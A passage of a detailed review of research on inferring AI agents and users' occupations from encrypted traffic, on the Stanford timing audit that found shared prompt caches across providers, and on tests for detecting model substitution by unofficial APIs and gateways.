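| Everything the browser sent and received | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The second row is higher largely because some agents give users links to particular outside websites. The automated browser followed these links half the time. Real users may click on them less often, in which case the first row is the better guide.

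Most of the agents that the classifier confused were general-purpose ones that wrote plain text, which supports the idea that much of an agent's signature comes from its tools. It also suggests that padding and grouping, which providers use to hide topics, would be a weak defence against identifying agents, because they don't hide a long pause followed by a picture.

The researchers made the test harder in some ways, such as by giving agents with similar functions the same prompts and mostly asking one question per conversation. But they also wrote prompts that called on each agent's speciality and discarded short replies that used no tools, which made it easier. Someone who asks an email-writing agent a casual question about health would get an ordinary text reply, which reveals little about the agent. The researchers also assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and that the observer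 can tell when the conversation starts.

The open-world scores are encouraging for an observer, but unfamiliar agents made up only about 6% of the recordings and would be much more common in real use. The 50 agents had about 48 million visits by August 2024, whereas all GPTs together had more than 172 million conversations by October 2024.

The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise which of five tasks an agent was doing, such as analysing a document or making an image. They report an F1 of 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix.

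### From agents to occupations

To infer a person's occupation, the researchers started with a US government database that lists the work activities in 923 occupations. They used a language model to label each agent with the activities it could help with. They then compared the agents a person used most with the activities typical of each broad occupational group, and ranked the groups. For someone who often used agents for diagnosis and medical literature, medical work would probably rank first.

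Language models also generated the simulated users. One model described a working day in each occupation, and another selected the five most useful agents for that day from a list of 55. For the "real-user" test, the researchers showed 55 agents to 49 people on a recruitment website and asked which they would be likely to use at work, but did not record their traffic. In both tests, the researchers altered some of the choices to imitate the mistakes a traffic classifier would make.

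The last two columns of the table show how often an observer would be right by always guessing the largest group, or the three largest, regardless of which agents the person used. These figures follow from the number of people in each group.

| Users | Right first guess | Right group in top three | Always naming the largest group | Always naming the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users in jobs well suited to AI | 41.2% | 73.9% | 21.2% | 51.7% |
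| 49 survey participants | 46.3% | 69.1% | 26.5% | 67.3% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 73.9% and 69.1% figures. The 69.1% is much less impressive than it looks, because always guessing managers, technologists, and clerical and service workers would have been right for 33 of the 49 participants, or 67%. This comparison is slightly unfair to AgentPrint, since an observer wouldn't know in advance which groups were the largest. AgentPrint's first guesses were also clearly more accurate than always guessing managers. People's choice of agents therefore seems to be related to their work, but 49 people are too few to measure how strongly.

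Another weakness of the simulation is that language models both invented the users and judged what the agents were good for, so the users and the judgements may reflect the same stereotypes about who uses what. Accuracy also varied widely between groups, with the right answer in the top three for 91% of simulated medical workers but only 29% of those in legal services. The overall figure fell to 58.9% when all 923 occupations were included.

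Other attempts to profile users have relied on invented people. Jeong and colleagues inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits from a simulated week of research questions, but they had worked some of the traits into the questions. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) reports high accuracy at sorting encrypted browsing traffic into 15 personas, but a language model played the personas from written instructions. Real people are less consistent than a character in a prompt, so their traffic may be harder to classify.

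### Teams of agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents. In the second half of their September 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell what kind of job such a team was doing. The ten kinds included bargaining, fixing software bugs, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. Each team had two to five agents, all using the same small Llama model. Either every agent could exchange messages with every other, or a central planner handed out the work and combined the results.

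The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Traffic the classifier used | Agents talk directly | Central planner |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| One agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| All agents, ignoring the amount of data | 54.0% | 58.7% |

The paper gives two different counts of runs, 2,838 and 3,970, so it is unclear how many these figures cover. Its abstract also gives a top accuracy of 90.7%, higher than any result in the body.

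Some of the accuracy may come from differences in task length. The ten kinds of job came from several collections, and a contract to analyse is usually much longer than a motion to debate. For this reason, the researchers excluded the user's side of the traffic when they sorted single prompts. They kept it here, and the most useful single measurement was the amount of data in the larger bursts that agents sent to the model. The last row of the table leaves out all measurements of size, so it is better evidence that the order and timing of the work also matter.

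How the team was organised also affected the signature. When the researchers trained a classifier on one arrangement and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An observer would therefore need examples from teams organised much like the target. The tests were also closed-world and used traffic that never left the researchers' own server.

These results complicate using traffic to check which model a service runs, because one model produced ten recognisably different patterns depending on the job. A customer comparing new traffic with an old recording would need to give the agents the same kind of work, organised in the same way, both times.

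### Finding unapproved agents at work

Employers have reason to want this kind of detection, because an agent can run commands and change files with the permissions of the employee who started it, and many companies don't know which agents their staff use. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 survey in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. The paper includes AgentPrint and the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues among the possible ways to find such agents, but raises several objections to relying on traffic.

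Traffic analysis gives only a probability that someone is using an AI agent, and it doesn't identify the program or the person. A probability may be enough to estimate how common agents are across a company, but it is a poor basis for accusing an employee. If an approved application and an employee's own script both use the same provider, the company sees two connections to that provider and little else. Traffic from a laptop used at home doesn't cross the company's network unless the company routes it through its own systems, and a model that runs entirely on the laptop sends no traffic to a provider.

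The researchers also object that traffic analysis comes uncomfortably close to reading content. An employer usually needs to know which tool someone is using, not what they are asking it. A classifier that recognises agents by their work can't easily identify the tool without also revealing something about the request. For instance, if an employee used an approved ChatGPT account to consult a GPT about cancer treatment, the method could reveal this to the employer even though it broke no rule.

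The researchers prefer a program they built for company computers. It looks for software that both contacts a known AI service and runs commands, then shows the user a notice. They tested it on one workstation with 12 simulated agents and nine harmless programs. It found every agent in most runs and raised no false alarms. Two simpler rules that ignored which service a program contacted each flagged four of the harmless programs. The test favoured the program because the researchers had used some of the same cases to correct it and scanned the computer just after each agent started. In a separate test, only about one scan in three detected an agent that worked on and off.

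The researchers did not compare their program with a traffic classifier, and they acknowledge that the rhythm of a streamed reply might help separate agents from similar software. Their program's clearest advantage is that an alarm identifies the software and the user, so someone can check it. The program can still harm privacy because, as the researchers point out, its hourly reports add up to a timeline of when an employee works with an agent.

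### What different observers could learn

AgentPrint also used a language model to rate what using an agent would suggest about a person. The model rated 12,432 GPTs, each with more than 1,000 conversations. It judged that about 80% gave at least a hint about the user's occupation, 4% about health, 2% about religion and 1% about politics. Nobody checked these judgments against real users. A person who consults an agent about breast cancer might be a patient, a patient's daughter or a nurse.

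By recognising the rarer agents its employees use, such as those on health or religion, an employer could learn things it should not know about people whose pay it controls. Inferring their occupations is of no use to it, because it already knows them. It can also often link the traffic to a named employee's computer. The law restricts such monitoring in some places. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that EU data protection law requires employers to have a legal basis and to collect no more than they need. In France, they must also tell employees about a monitoring device beforehand, and firms with at least 50 employees must consult the works council.

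An internet provider usually sees one connection for a whole household, so it may not know who was using an agent. But it knows the subscriber's name and address and could collect traffic for years. Years of traffic would help because AgentPrint's guesses improved as more of a person's agents became visible. Occupation is useful to advertisers, and Jeong and colleagues warn that providers or data brokers could sell what they infer from agents' traffic. A VPN would hide the names of the sites that a local agent visits, but much of the traffic pattern from an agent on ChatGPT would probably remain visible.

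A state may be able to collect traffic from many providers and match it with other records. It could also watch only for a short list of agents. The language model rated only 25 of the 12,432 GPTs as pointing directly to a political view, so a list of them would be easy to draw up. Finding their users would be harder, because they would be so rare that even occasional false alarms would outnumber them, and AgentPrint's tests were far too small to show how often false alarms occur. A state that can order the AI company to hand over its records doesn't need to infer this from traffic, so traffic analysis would be most useful when the company is abroad or refuses to cooperate.

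## The Stanford audit of prompt caching

In autumn 2024, five researchers at Stanford University showed, by timing replies, that several AI companies were saving work done on one customer's prompt and reusing it for another's. The companies had not told their customers about this, but an ordinary customer could detect it with the same method. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such sharing at seven of the 17 providers tested. The evidence was much stronger than what a traffic classifier provides about a model's identity, largely because the researchers asked a simpler question.

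### What a cache saves

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can start its reply, and many prompts begin with the same text. A shop's chatbot, for instance, might send the same 3,000 tokens of instructions before every customer's question. With prompt caching, the service keeps the results of processing that opening, so for the next prompt the model only has to process the new part and write a new reply. OpenAI stores these intermediate results rather than the text, and charges up to 95% less for the tokens it reuses.

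The match must be exact and start at the first token. "The library opens at nine on Saturdays" and "The library opens at nine on Sundays" share their first six tokens, so a service could reuse its work on those six. If the second sentence began with "Our library", the service could reuse nothing. In practice, providers cache only much longer openings, at least 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's newest models, and keep them for minutes or hours.

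Reusing work shortens the wait for the first token. *Prompt caching*, Fireworks AI's customer guide, puts the reduction at as much as 80%. A fast reply to a long prompt therefore suggests that the service has recently processed the same opening.

### Two sets of requests

Gu and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a provider had no cache, or more exactly that sending it a prompt did not affect how quickly it answered later ones. They did this by comparing two sets of requests.

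Each request in the first set was a new prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody was likely to have sent before. For the second set, one account sent a prompt of this kind between one and 25 times. Another account, or sometimes the same one, then sent a prompt that differed only in its last 250 tokens, and the researchers timed only this final request. They limited the timed replies to one token so that reply length would not affect the timings. If the service used a cache, replies in the second set should tend to be faster. Otherwise, the waits in both sets should follow the same distribution.

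The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind in random order and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible cut-off time, this test compares the share of replies in each set that had arrived by then. It then takes the largest gap in favour of the repeated openings, *D*. With 250 timings in each set, the chance of a gap at least this large when there is no cache is roughly

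probability ≈ e^(−250 × *D*²)

Suppose 70% of the replies to repeated openings arrive within 300 milliseconds, compared with 40% of the replies to new prompts, and no other cut-off gives a bigger gap. Then *D* is 0.3, and the probability is about one in six billion. If *D* were 0.2, the probability would be about one in 22,000.

Only the first of these results would have counted as evidence of a cache. The researchers set their significance threshold at 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, and made it stricter when they ran several versions of a test on the same provider. Many scientific fields accept one in 20. At the audit's threshold, a thousand tests would have at most a one in 100,000 chance of producing any false alarms.

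The tests were also cheap. The researchers' earlier write-up, *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, puts the cost of the longest version at $1.69 to $8.44 per chat model.

### Seven shared caches

The audit ran in September and early October 2024. The researchers first used one account for both roles, then two accounts in the same organisation, then two unrelated customers. They moved to the next stage only if they had found caching in the previous one.

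The Stanford researchers detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Anthropic shared a cache only between users in the same organisation. The other seven (Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared one between unrelated customers, though OpenAI did so only for an embedding model, a kind of model used for searching documents. For its chat model, GPT-4o mini, OpenAI shared a cache only within an organisation.

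The chat model results were a useful check on the method because they matched the policy that OpenAI and Anthropic had already documented. When OpenAI announced the feature, it promised that "Prompt caches are not shared between organizations." The results also count against the possibility that a run of requests speeds up a service for reasons unrelated to caching, perhaps by waking an idle machine. The tests of unrelated customers on GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku began with the same kind of run, and the later replies were not detectably faster.

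The test was less reliable at showing that a provider had no cache. DeepSeek openly cached prompts and reported how many tokens it had reused, yet its response times showed no significant difference. So at least nine of the 17 providers had caches, although the test detected only eight. The audit also found no caching at Together AI, which one of the researchers co-founded. The researchers disclosed the connection and say they tested every provider in the same way.

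### What another customer could learn

If unrelated customers share a cache, a fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Someone with a copy of a confidential contract could check whether anyone had asked a model about it. The timing wouldn't show who had asked, but in a small industry that might be easy to guess.

A single fast reply was much weaker evidence than the full audit. Average precision, the same kind of score used in Whisper Leak, was mostly around 0.8 for single timings, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Enough noisy timings can show that a cache exists, even if no single timing shows that a particular prompt is in the cache. Repeating the check for a particular prompt doesn't help much, because the first attempt may add that prompt to the cache.

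Gu and colleagues could not extract a prompt they didn't already know, because each step may have thousands of possible next tokens and one wrong guess breaks the match. They thought filling in a known template, such as a form with a space for personal details, might be easier. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) recovered a short test string through one commercial service, but they had planted it themselves and it carried only 16 bits of information.

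### The design of an OpenAI model

The OpenAI model with the shared cache was text-embedding-3-small. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI had not published the model's design, but the audit revealed part of it.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a type of neural network that processes each token by relating it to others in the text. A decoder-only Transformer relates each token only to the ones before it, while an encoder also relates it to the ones after it. Almost all chat models are decoder-only, but the leading open embedding models include both kinds.

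A Transformer can reuse its work on the start of a text when the ending changes only if it is decoder-only. If "Saturdays" becomes "Sundays" in the library sentence, a decoder-only model's results for the first six tokens stay the same. In an encoder, the new last word affects the results for all the earlier ones, so the model has to process the whole sentence again. OpenAI's embedding model responded faster when a text started the same way as an earlier one but ended differently. If it is a Transformer, as the researchers assumed, it must be decoder-only.

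The researchers also checked that OpenAI was not returning a stored answer. When they changed the ending of a prompt, the list of numbers changed too. When they sent the same prompt several times, the fast responses usually differed from the normal ones by about 0.00001 in each number. The researchers suspect that the service stored its saved work at lower precision. Unusually slow responses also differed slightly, which they could not explain.

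The audit found no caching in embedding models from Cohere, Google and Mistral, but this does not reveal their design. They could be encoders, have no cache or have one that the test missed. The positive result indicated a decoder-only model, but that is not enough to identify the model, since almost every chatbot on the market is decoder-only.

### What the providers changed

In October 2024, the researchers reported their findings to each provider where they had detected caching, then waited 60 days before publishing. According to *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, at least five providers made changes. OpenAI stopped sharing its embedding cache between organisations before publication.

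The table compares the audit's results with the policies that five of the eight providers now publish. The policies come from the OpenAI and Fireworks AI guides and from the Anthropic, DeepInfra and Microsoft pages titled *Prompt caching*.

| Provider | Who shared a cache in 2024 | Who can share one under the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All customers for the embedding model, one organisation for GPT-4o mini | One organisation |
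| Microsoft Azure | All customers for the embedding model | One Azure subscription |
| Deep Infra | All customers | One account |
| Fireworks AI | All customers | One account on the standard service, everyone using the same dedicated deployment |
| Anthropic | One organisation | One workspace within an organisation, or the whole organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud |

All five now keep unrelated customers' caches separate on their standard services. Fireworks AI cites timing attacks as a reason, and warns that a dedicated deployment still carries a minor risk unless the customer separates its users' caches. OpenAI recommends a similar precaution for applications with many users. Microsoft's statement appears on a page about chat and similar models, so it is less clear whether it covers the embedding model for which the audit found cache sharing.

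Not every company separates customers by default. Weights & Biases was not part of the audit, but according to its *Prefix caching*, its service may reuse work on matching prompts across shared machines unless the customer asks it not to.

A published policy also doesn't prove what a service does. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) applied the audit's threshold to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks AI in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used them directly. Timing alone was poor evidence for OpenAI because it failed to reveal caching even within one account, but Fahey also relied on the number of reused tokens that OpenAI reports. At Groq, replies that used the cache took longer to start on average than replies that didn't, the opposite of what the Stanford researchers had assumed.

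Sharing reappeared at all three providers when customers connected through the gateway OpenRouter. OpenRouter forwarded their requests under its own account, so the providers treated them as one customer. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider accounts. In 2026, Sun and colleagues found sharing between OpenRouter customers for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried about a third of the volume in their sample. They relied mainly on reported token counts rather than timing.

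Separate caches protect customers from one another, but they don't hide the model's design, because a customer can repeat the embedding test with a single account. The Stanford researchers saw no privacy reason to prevent this, but said a provider could do so by turning off caching or delaying cached replies until they took as long as uncached ones. Sun and Xiao (*Where the Savings Go*, 2026) found that delaying only the cached reply doesn't fully hide the caching, because the requests waiting behind it also finish sooner.

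### Why timing was enough here

The Stanford researchers needed to know only whether repeating a prompt's opening made the reply start sooner, not how fast the provider's machines were or how far away. They sent both sets of requests to the same model on the same service in random order, so a busy server or a slow network should have affected both sets about equally. The important difference between the sets was whether the service had seen the opening before, which the researchers controlled.

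The researchers used long prompts because cached prompts were fairly easy to detect above about 1,000 tokens, while detection of very short ones was no better than guessing. Some providers also reported how long their servers had taken, which removed network delay from the measurements.

A customer who wants to know which model is answering can't make such a controlled comparison. They could time the suspect service against a trusted copy of the advertised model, but the two may differ in hardware, software and load. The same statistical test could then show with near certainty that the response times differ, without showing that the models do. Collecting more timings would make this problem worse, because even a trivial difference between two networks will eventually become statistically significant. Tests that compare the text of the replies depend much less on server speed.

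The audit needed no recordings of other models, because it compared each provider only with itself. Its measurements also would not have identified a model. On Fireworks AI, the researchers detected caching in Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and how easily they detected it had no clear relationship to model size.

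## Substituted models in unofficial APIs and gateways

A customer who suspects that a service has swapped its model has to compare the service with the real model, which the Stanford researchers did not have to do. Researchers have made this comparison for dozens of commercial services, mostly by examining the text of the replies, and many services didn't match. In two of these studies, published in 2026, response times were a poor guide to which services had failed. The text tests also have a serious weakness, because a hidden instruction or a changed setting can make an honest service look as if it has swapped its model.

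### Seventeen shadow APIs

Some AI developers don't sell to customers in certain countries, and their prices can be too high for students and small research groups. Unofficial services offer the same models without the restrictions, often at a discount. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs. By their definition, a shadow API sells access through its own accounts and doesn't disclose where it sends customers' requests. This excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

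The researchers began with 2,113 papers that had public code and were accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Among these, they found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search with each new shadow API they found until there were no more. They found 17 services in total, which appeared in 187 research papers. If the services swap models, some published results may describe the wrong model.

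Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. The researchers chose three for a detailed audit because these were popular, open to the public and offered all eight models to be tested. This gave 24 endpoints, each the address where a program reaches one model on one service. The three were not a random sample, so the results don't show how common substitution is across the market.

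### What seemed to answer instead

The main identity test was LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar replies. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right model, but their replies were much less similar to that model's usual replies than the official service's were.

| Advertised model | Closest match on service A | Closest match on service E | Closest match on service H |
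|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5 7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | GLM-4 9B | Correct |
| GPT-5 mini | Correct but distant | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct but distant | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek V3-0324 | Correct but distant | Gemma 2 9B |
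| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | Correct | DeepSeek Chat |

Only four of the 11 wrong matches were to a small open model from another company. The other seven were to models from the same developer as the advertised model, and in two of those cases the matched model was larger than the advertised one. A service trying to save money has no obvious reason to deliver GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5 mini, so these two matches may be test errors.

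LLMmap matched the GPT-5 offered by two services to GLM-4 9B, a small open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of identity tests, cites this result as a documented swap. However, the two services scored only about two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A model with 9 billion parameters should have done far worse. LLMmap can only return models on its list, so the replies may have come from a stronger model that wasn't on it, or from GPT-5 with altered instructions.

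The evidence against service H's GPT-4o mini is more convincing. Its replies looked like those of Qwen2.5 7B, and its mathematics score dropped sharply. Tested by itself, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3% on AIME, compared with 14% for the official GPT-4o mini. On difficult science questions, the two models scored 43% and 45% respectively, so a customer who checked only science would have noticed nothing wrong. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for this model.

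On all three services, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real one, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. The researchers suspect that the services reduced or turned off the model's reasoning to cut costs, though they could not confirm this.

To check their tests, the researchers built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised models in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. At a 3% error rate, testing 24 endpoints that serve the advertised model would produce fewer than one wrong result on average, so errors at that rate can't explain 11. But the researchers don't report adding hidden instructions to the endpoints serving the advertised model, as real services often do, and the true error rate could be higher.

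### Ten commercial gateways

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, Internet Measurement Conference, October 2026) reports tests of ten commercial gateways, which it doesn't name. The researchers asked each model 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, five times each. Their classifier used features such as whether the answer was right, how many steps the model wrote out and how long the reply was. On official services, it had an average F1 of about 97% across 24 models.

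When the researchers bought access to GPT-5 directly from OpenAI, 97% of the replies matched GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered the model, the match rate ranged from 13% to 97%. Of the 31 combinations of gateway and model in the main results, 11 had match rates above 90% and six had rates below 60%. One gateway reached 94% for GPT-5 but only 58% for Claude Sonnet 4, so a high match rate for one model does not guarantee a high rate for another at the same gateway.

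The share of replies that match can differ from the share of requests that reached the right model. At one gateway, 48% of the replies to GPT-5 requests matched. If a substitute's replies never match, GPT-5 answered about half of those requests. But a hidden instruction to keep answers short could also lower the match rate, because it would change the length and number of steps in every reply.

Lin and colleagues also tested memory with a conversation of 25 turns. The official GPT-4o remembered its assigned identity and the user's preference in all five runs. At one gateway, the model passed the second-to-last check in only one of five runs and the last check in only two. The gateway may have used a weaker model or dropped the start of the conversation to save money.

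The billing results are less ambiguous, because a customer can multiply the reported number of tokens by the published price. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged the correct amount, one charged 8% too much, and another charged 63% too much.

### How replies give a model away

Earlier research had already raised doubts about services that host open models. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models produced text that differed statistically from the output of the published weights (the model's parameters), a result that Bruckner gives as a main reason for studying the problem. Their method, model equality testing, collects replies to the same prompts from the suspect service and from a trusted copy. It then measures how similar the replies are:

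difference = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If one model wrote both sets of replies, two replies from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set, so the difference between the two similarities should be close to zero. The test compares the text character by character. It can show that two services behave differently, but not why or which model is responding. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used it as a second check on the three shadow APIs and found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

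*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test. It ranks one reply from the service among many from a trusted copy of the model, according to how predictable the words are under that copy. With 99 trusted replies, a reply from the same model is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. If replies to many prompts cluster near one end of the ranking, a different model may have produced them. The auditor needs a copy that provides token probabilities, so the test mainly suits open models.

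Bruckner's test needs only a one-word reply to a request such as naming a random colour or a random number from 1 to 100. Language models are bad at producing random answers. In 30 attempts at the number request in English, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 usually returned 47 and Llama 3.3 usually 53. Bruckner used ten such requests in four languages and collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for $34.

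The test scores how much two sets of answers differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Bruckner found a median of 0.14 for two samples from the same model and 0.46 for samples from different models. At the cut-off where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts wrong ones, each error occurred 7.3% of the time. This equal error rate rose to 10.6% with only eight of the 40 combinations of question and language, or about 120 answers. The method excludes models that always reason before answering.

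In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Their test repeats five multiple-choice questions 50 times each. It distinguished the advertised model from a different one in all 240 pairings, though some pairs were closer than others. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to build a reusable reference.

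### When only some requests go elsewhere

When a service sends only some requests to a cheaper model, most replies still come from the advertised model, so an average over all replies changes little. *API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm, looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write.

The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising it finds each reply:

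score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ expected spread

Honest providers choose different temperatures, which make all the replies a little more or less surprising. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the service if there are too many. The limit was between five and eight in a batch of 200, depending on the model and type of request.

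If a service substitutes 10% of requests, about 20 replies in a batch of 200 come from the other model. The researchers mixed real replies in this proportion and tried 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. In 13 of them, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics card. For each of 26 ordinary endpoints without substitution, at most 7% of audits raised a false alarm.

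The hardest substitution to detect was an older Qwen model replacing a newer one of the same size. With long replies from the developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older model answered a quarter of the requests. When another company hosted the same older model, the test detected it 69% of the time, even though it answered only 10% of requests. Detection can therefore depend as much on how a company runs the substitute as on which model it is.

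Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, calculate how many requests an audit needs. Their method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings. In the simplest case, where the real model's replies almost never look suspicious, the number is

requests needed = ln(1 ÷ acceptable chance of a miss) ÷ (share substituted × chance of recognising a substitute's reply)

Suppose a service sends 10% of requests to a substitute model, and the auditor can recognise half of the substitute's replies and accepts a 5% chance of missing the fraud. The audit then needs about 60 requests. Halving the substitution rate doubles that number, or roughly quadruples it if the two models write very similar replies.

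In a test with replies from 17 models and 80 requests per audit, IRIS caught 30% substitution 85% of the time on average. The average covers 218 of the 272 possible model pairs. The other 54 pairs were mostly closely related models or had replies that weren't distinctive enough.

### How an honest provider can fail

Many providers add instructions that the customer never sees, perhaps telling the model to be polite or to give short answers. Wang and colleagues ran five small open models with and without added instructions to measure their effect on each test. The models never changed, so every alarm was false. The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly flagged. The last row is AgentProv, the researchers' own test.

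| Test | A single space added | Short instruction | Customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Rank-based test | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| LLMmap, adapted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| AgentProv | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

Five models are too few to estimate error rates precisely, but one extra space could trigger a false alarm. Such changes are also common. Wang and colleagues compared the prompt token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the counts that each model's official format would produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints, in some cases because of hidden instructions.

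These results weaken the second check on the shadow APIs, which used model equality testing. LLMmap did better in this comparison, but its 20% is still much higher than the 3% that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured on their own honest endpoints.

AgentProv avoids much of the problem by ignoring the text of the replies. It gives the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one the model picks. A polite tone changes the wording of a reply but rarely the choice of tool. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models. It flagged two of nine real endpoints, while model equality testing flagged eight. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right. AgentProv was less sensitive to partial substitution and missed it when half the replies were genuine.

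Other text tests are also sensitive to hidden instructions. One provider openly documents the instructions it adds, and API-TAIL flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Miao and colleagues changed the instructions and settings of four genuine models. Instructions to answer directly, write in lowercase or use a particular format made their test flag DeepSeek's model almost every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes but usually failed after more drastic ones.

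Temperature is easier to allow for. When only the temperature changed, IRIS estimated that 4% of the replies came from another model, compared with 53% when the model was different. Other settings can still cause errors. Some providers, including the developer of one Qwen model, use a penalty that discourages repetition. When API-TAIL left such penalties out of its calculations, its test flagged the developer's own service 27% of the time.

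It is harder to judge whether a quantized (lower-precision) copy counts as a substituted model, because a customer may reasonably object to one. IRIS could tell providers of the same open model apart in 14 of 15 pairs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to differences in precision and in the low-level software that does the calculations. Bruckner found that ten of 34 pairs of providers differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure, an official channel, had a difference score of 0.39, not far below the 0.46 typical of different models.

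False alarms are only one of the possible errors, since research shows that a dishonest provider can also imitate another model's fingerprint.

### Why half the flags could be wrong

Even a fairly accurate test can wrongly flag many honest providers if few providers substitute models. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 endpoints substitute models, and that a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest endpoints. The test would flag 45 endpoints that substitute models and about 48 that don't.

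| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest endpoints | 50 | 45 |
| Honest endpoints | 950 | about 48 |
| All endpoints | 1,000 | about 93 |

About half the flags would be correct. If 45% of the endpoints cheated instead, about 94% would be. A failed test is therefore more likely to indicate real cheating by an anonymous reseller in a market where fraud is common than by a provider with a good record.

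A second test would help greatly if its errors were independent of the first test's. In the illustration, a second test with the same accuracy would again flag about 40 of the 45 dishonest endpoints, but only two or three of the honest ones. But if a hidden instruction caused the first false alarm, it may well cause another. A second test that doesn't depend on the wording of the reply would therefore be better, and timing seems like an obvious candidate.

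### Response times were a poor guide

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured how much response times varied at each of the 24 shadow endpoints. They classed an endpoint as unstable if its response times varied more than twice as much as the official service's on either of two sets of questions. By this standard, six of the 11 endpoints that matched the wrong model were unstable, as were six of the 13 that matched the right one. This difference is far too small to be useful evidence of substitution.

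Some individual results were even more misleading. None of the GPT endpoints was unstable, even though two looked like GLM-4 and one looked like Qwen. The Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints matched the right model on all three services, but their response times on the mathematics questions varied 2.5 to 4.7 times as much as the official ones.

The gateway study's results show a similar pattern. The table shows GPT-4o at four of the ten gateways. Variation is the standard deviation of response times on mathematics questions divided by their average.

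| Service | Replies that matched GPT-4o | Variation in response time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98% | 0.63 |
| Gateway 1 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Gateway 2 | 93% | 0.92 |
| Gateway 3 | 62% | 0.68 |
| Gateway 4 | 95% | 0.42 |

Irregular timing did not consistently accompany mismatched replies. The gateway with the most irregular timing had the fewest matching replies, but Gateway 2 was nearly as irregular and matched well, while Gateway 3 had almost the same variation as OpenAI and matched badly. Lin and colleagues treat response time only as supporting evidence, because it also depends on the network and on how busy the gateway is. Their measurements include the time spent on up to 15 retries after a failed request, so a few server errors could make a gateway's timing look erratic even if it serves the advertised model.

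Even so, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that auditors flag any service whose variation exceeds 0.15. It isn't clear whether they mean variation between single replies or between the averages of whole sessions. If they mean single replies, the rule is far too strict, because it would have flagged every gateway in the gateway study and also OpenAI's own GPT-4o, which varied by 0.35 to 0.67.

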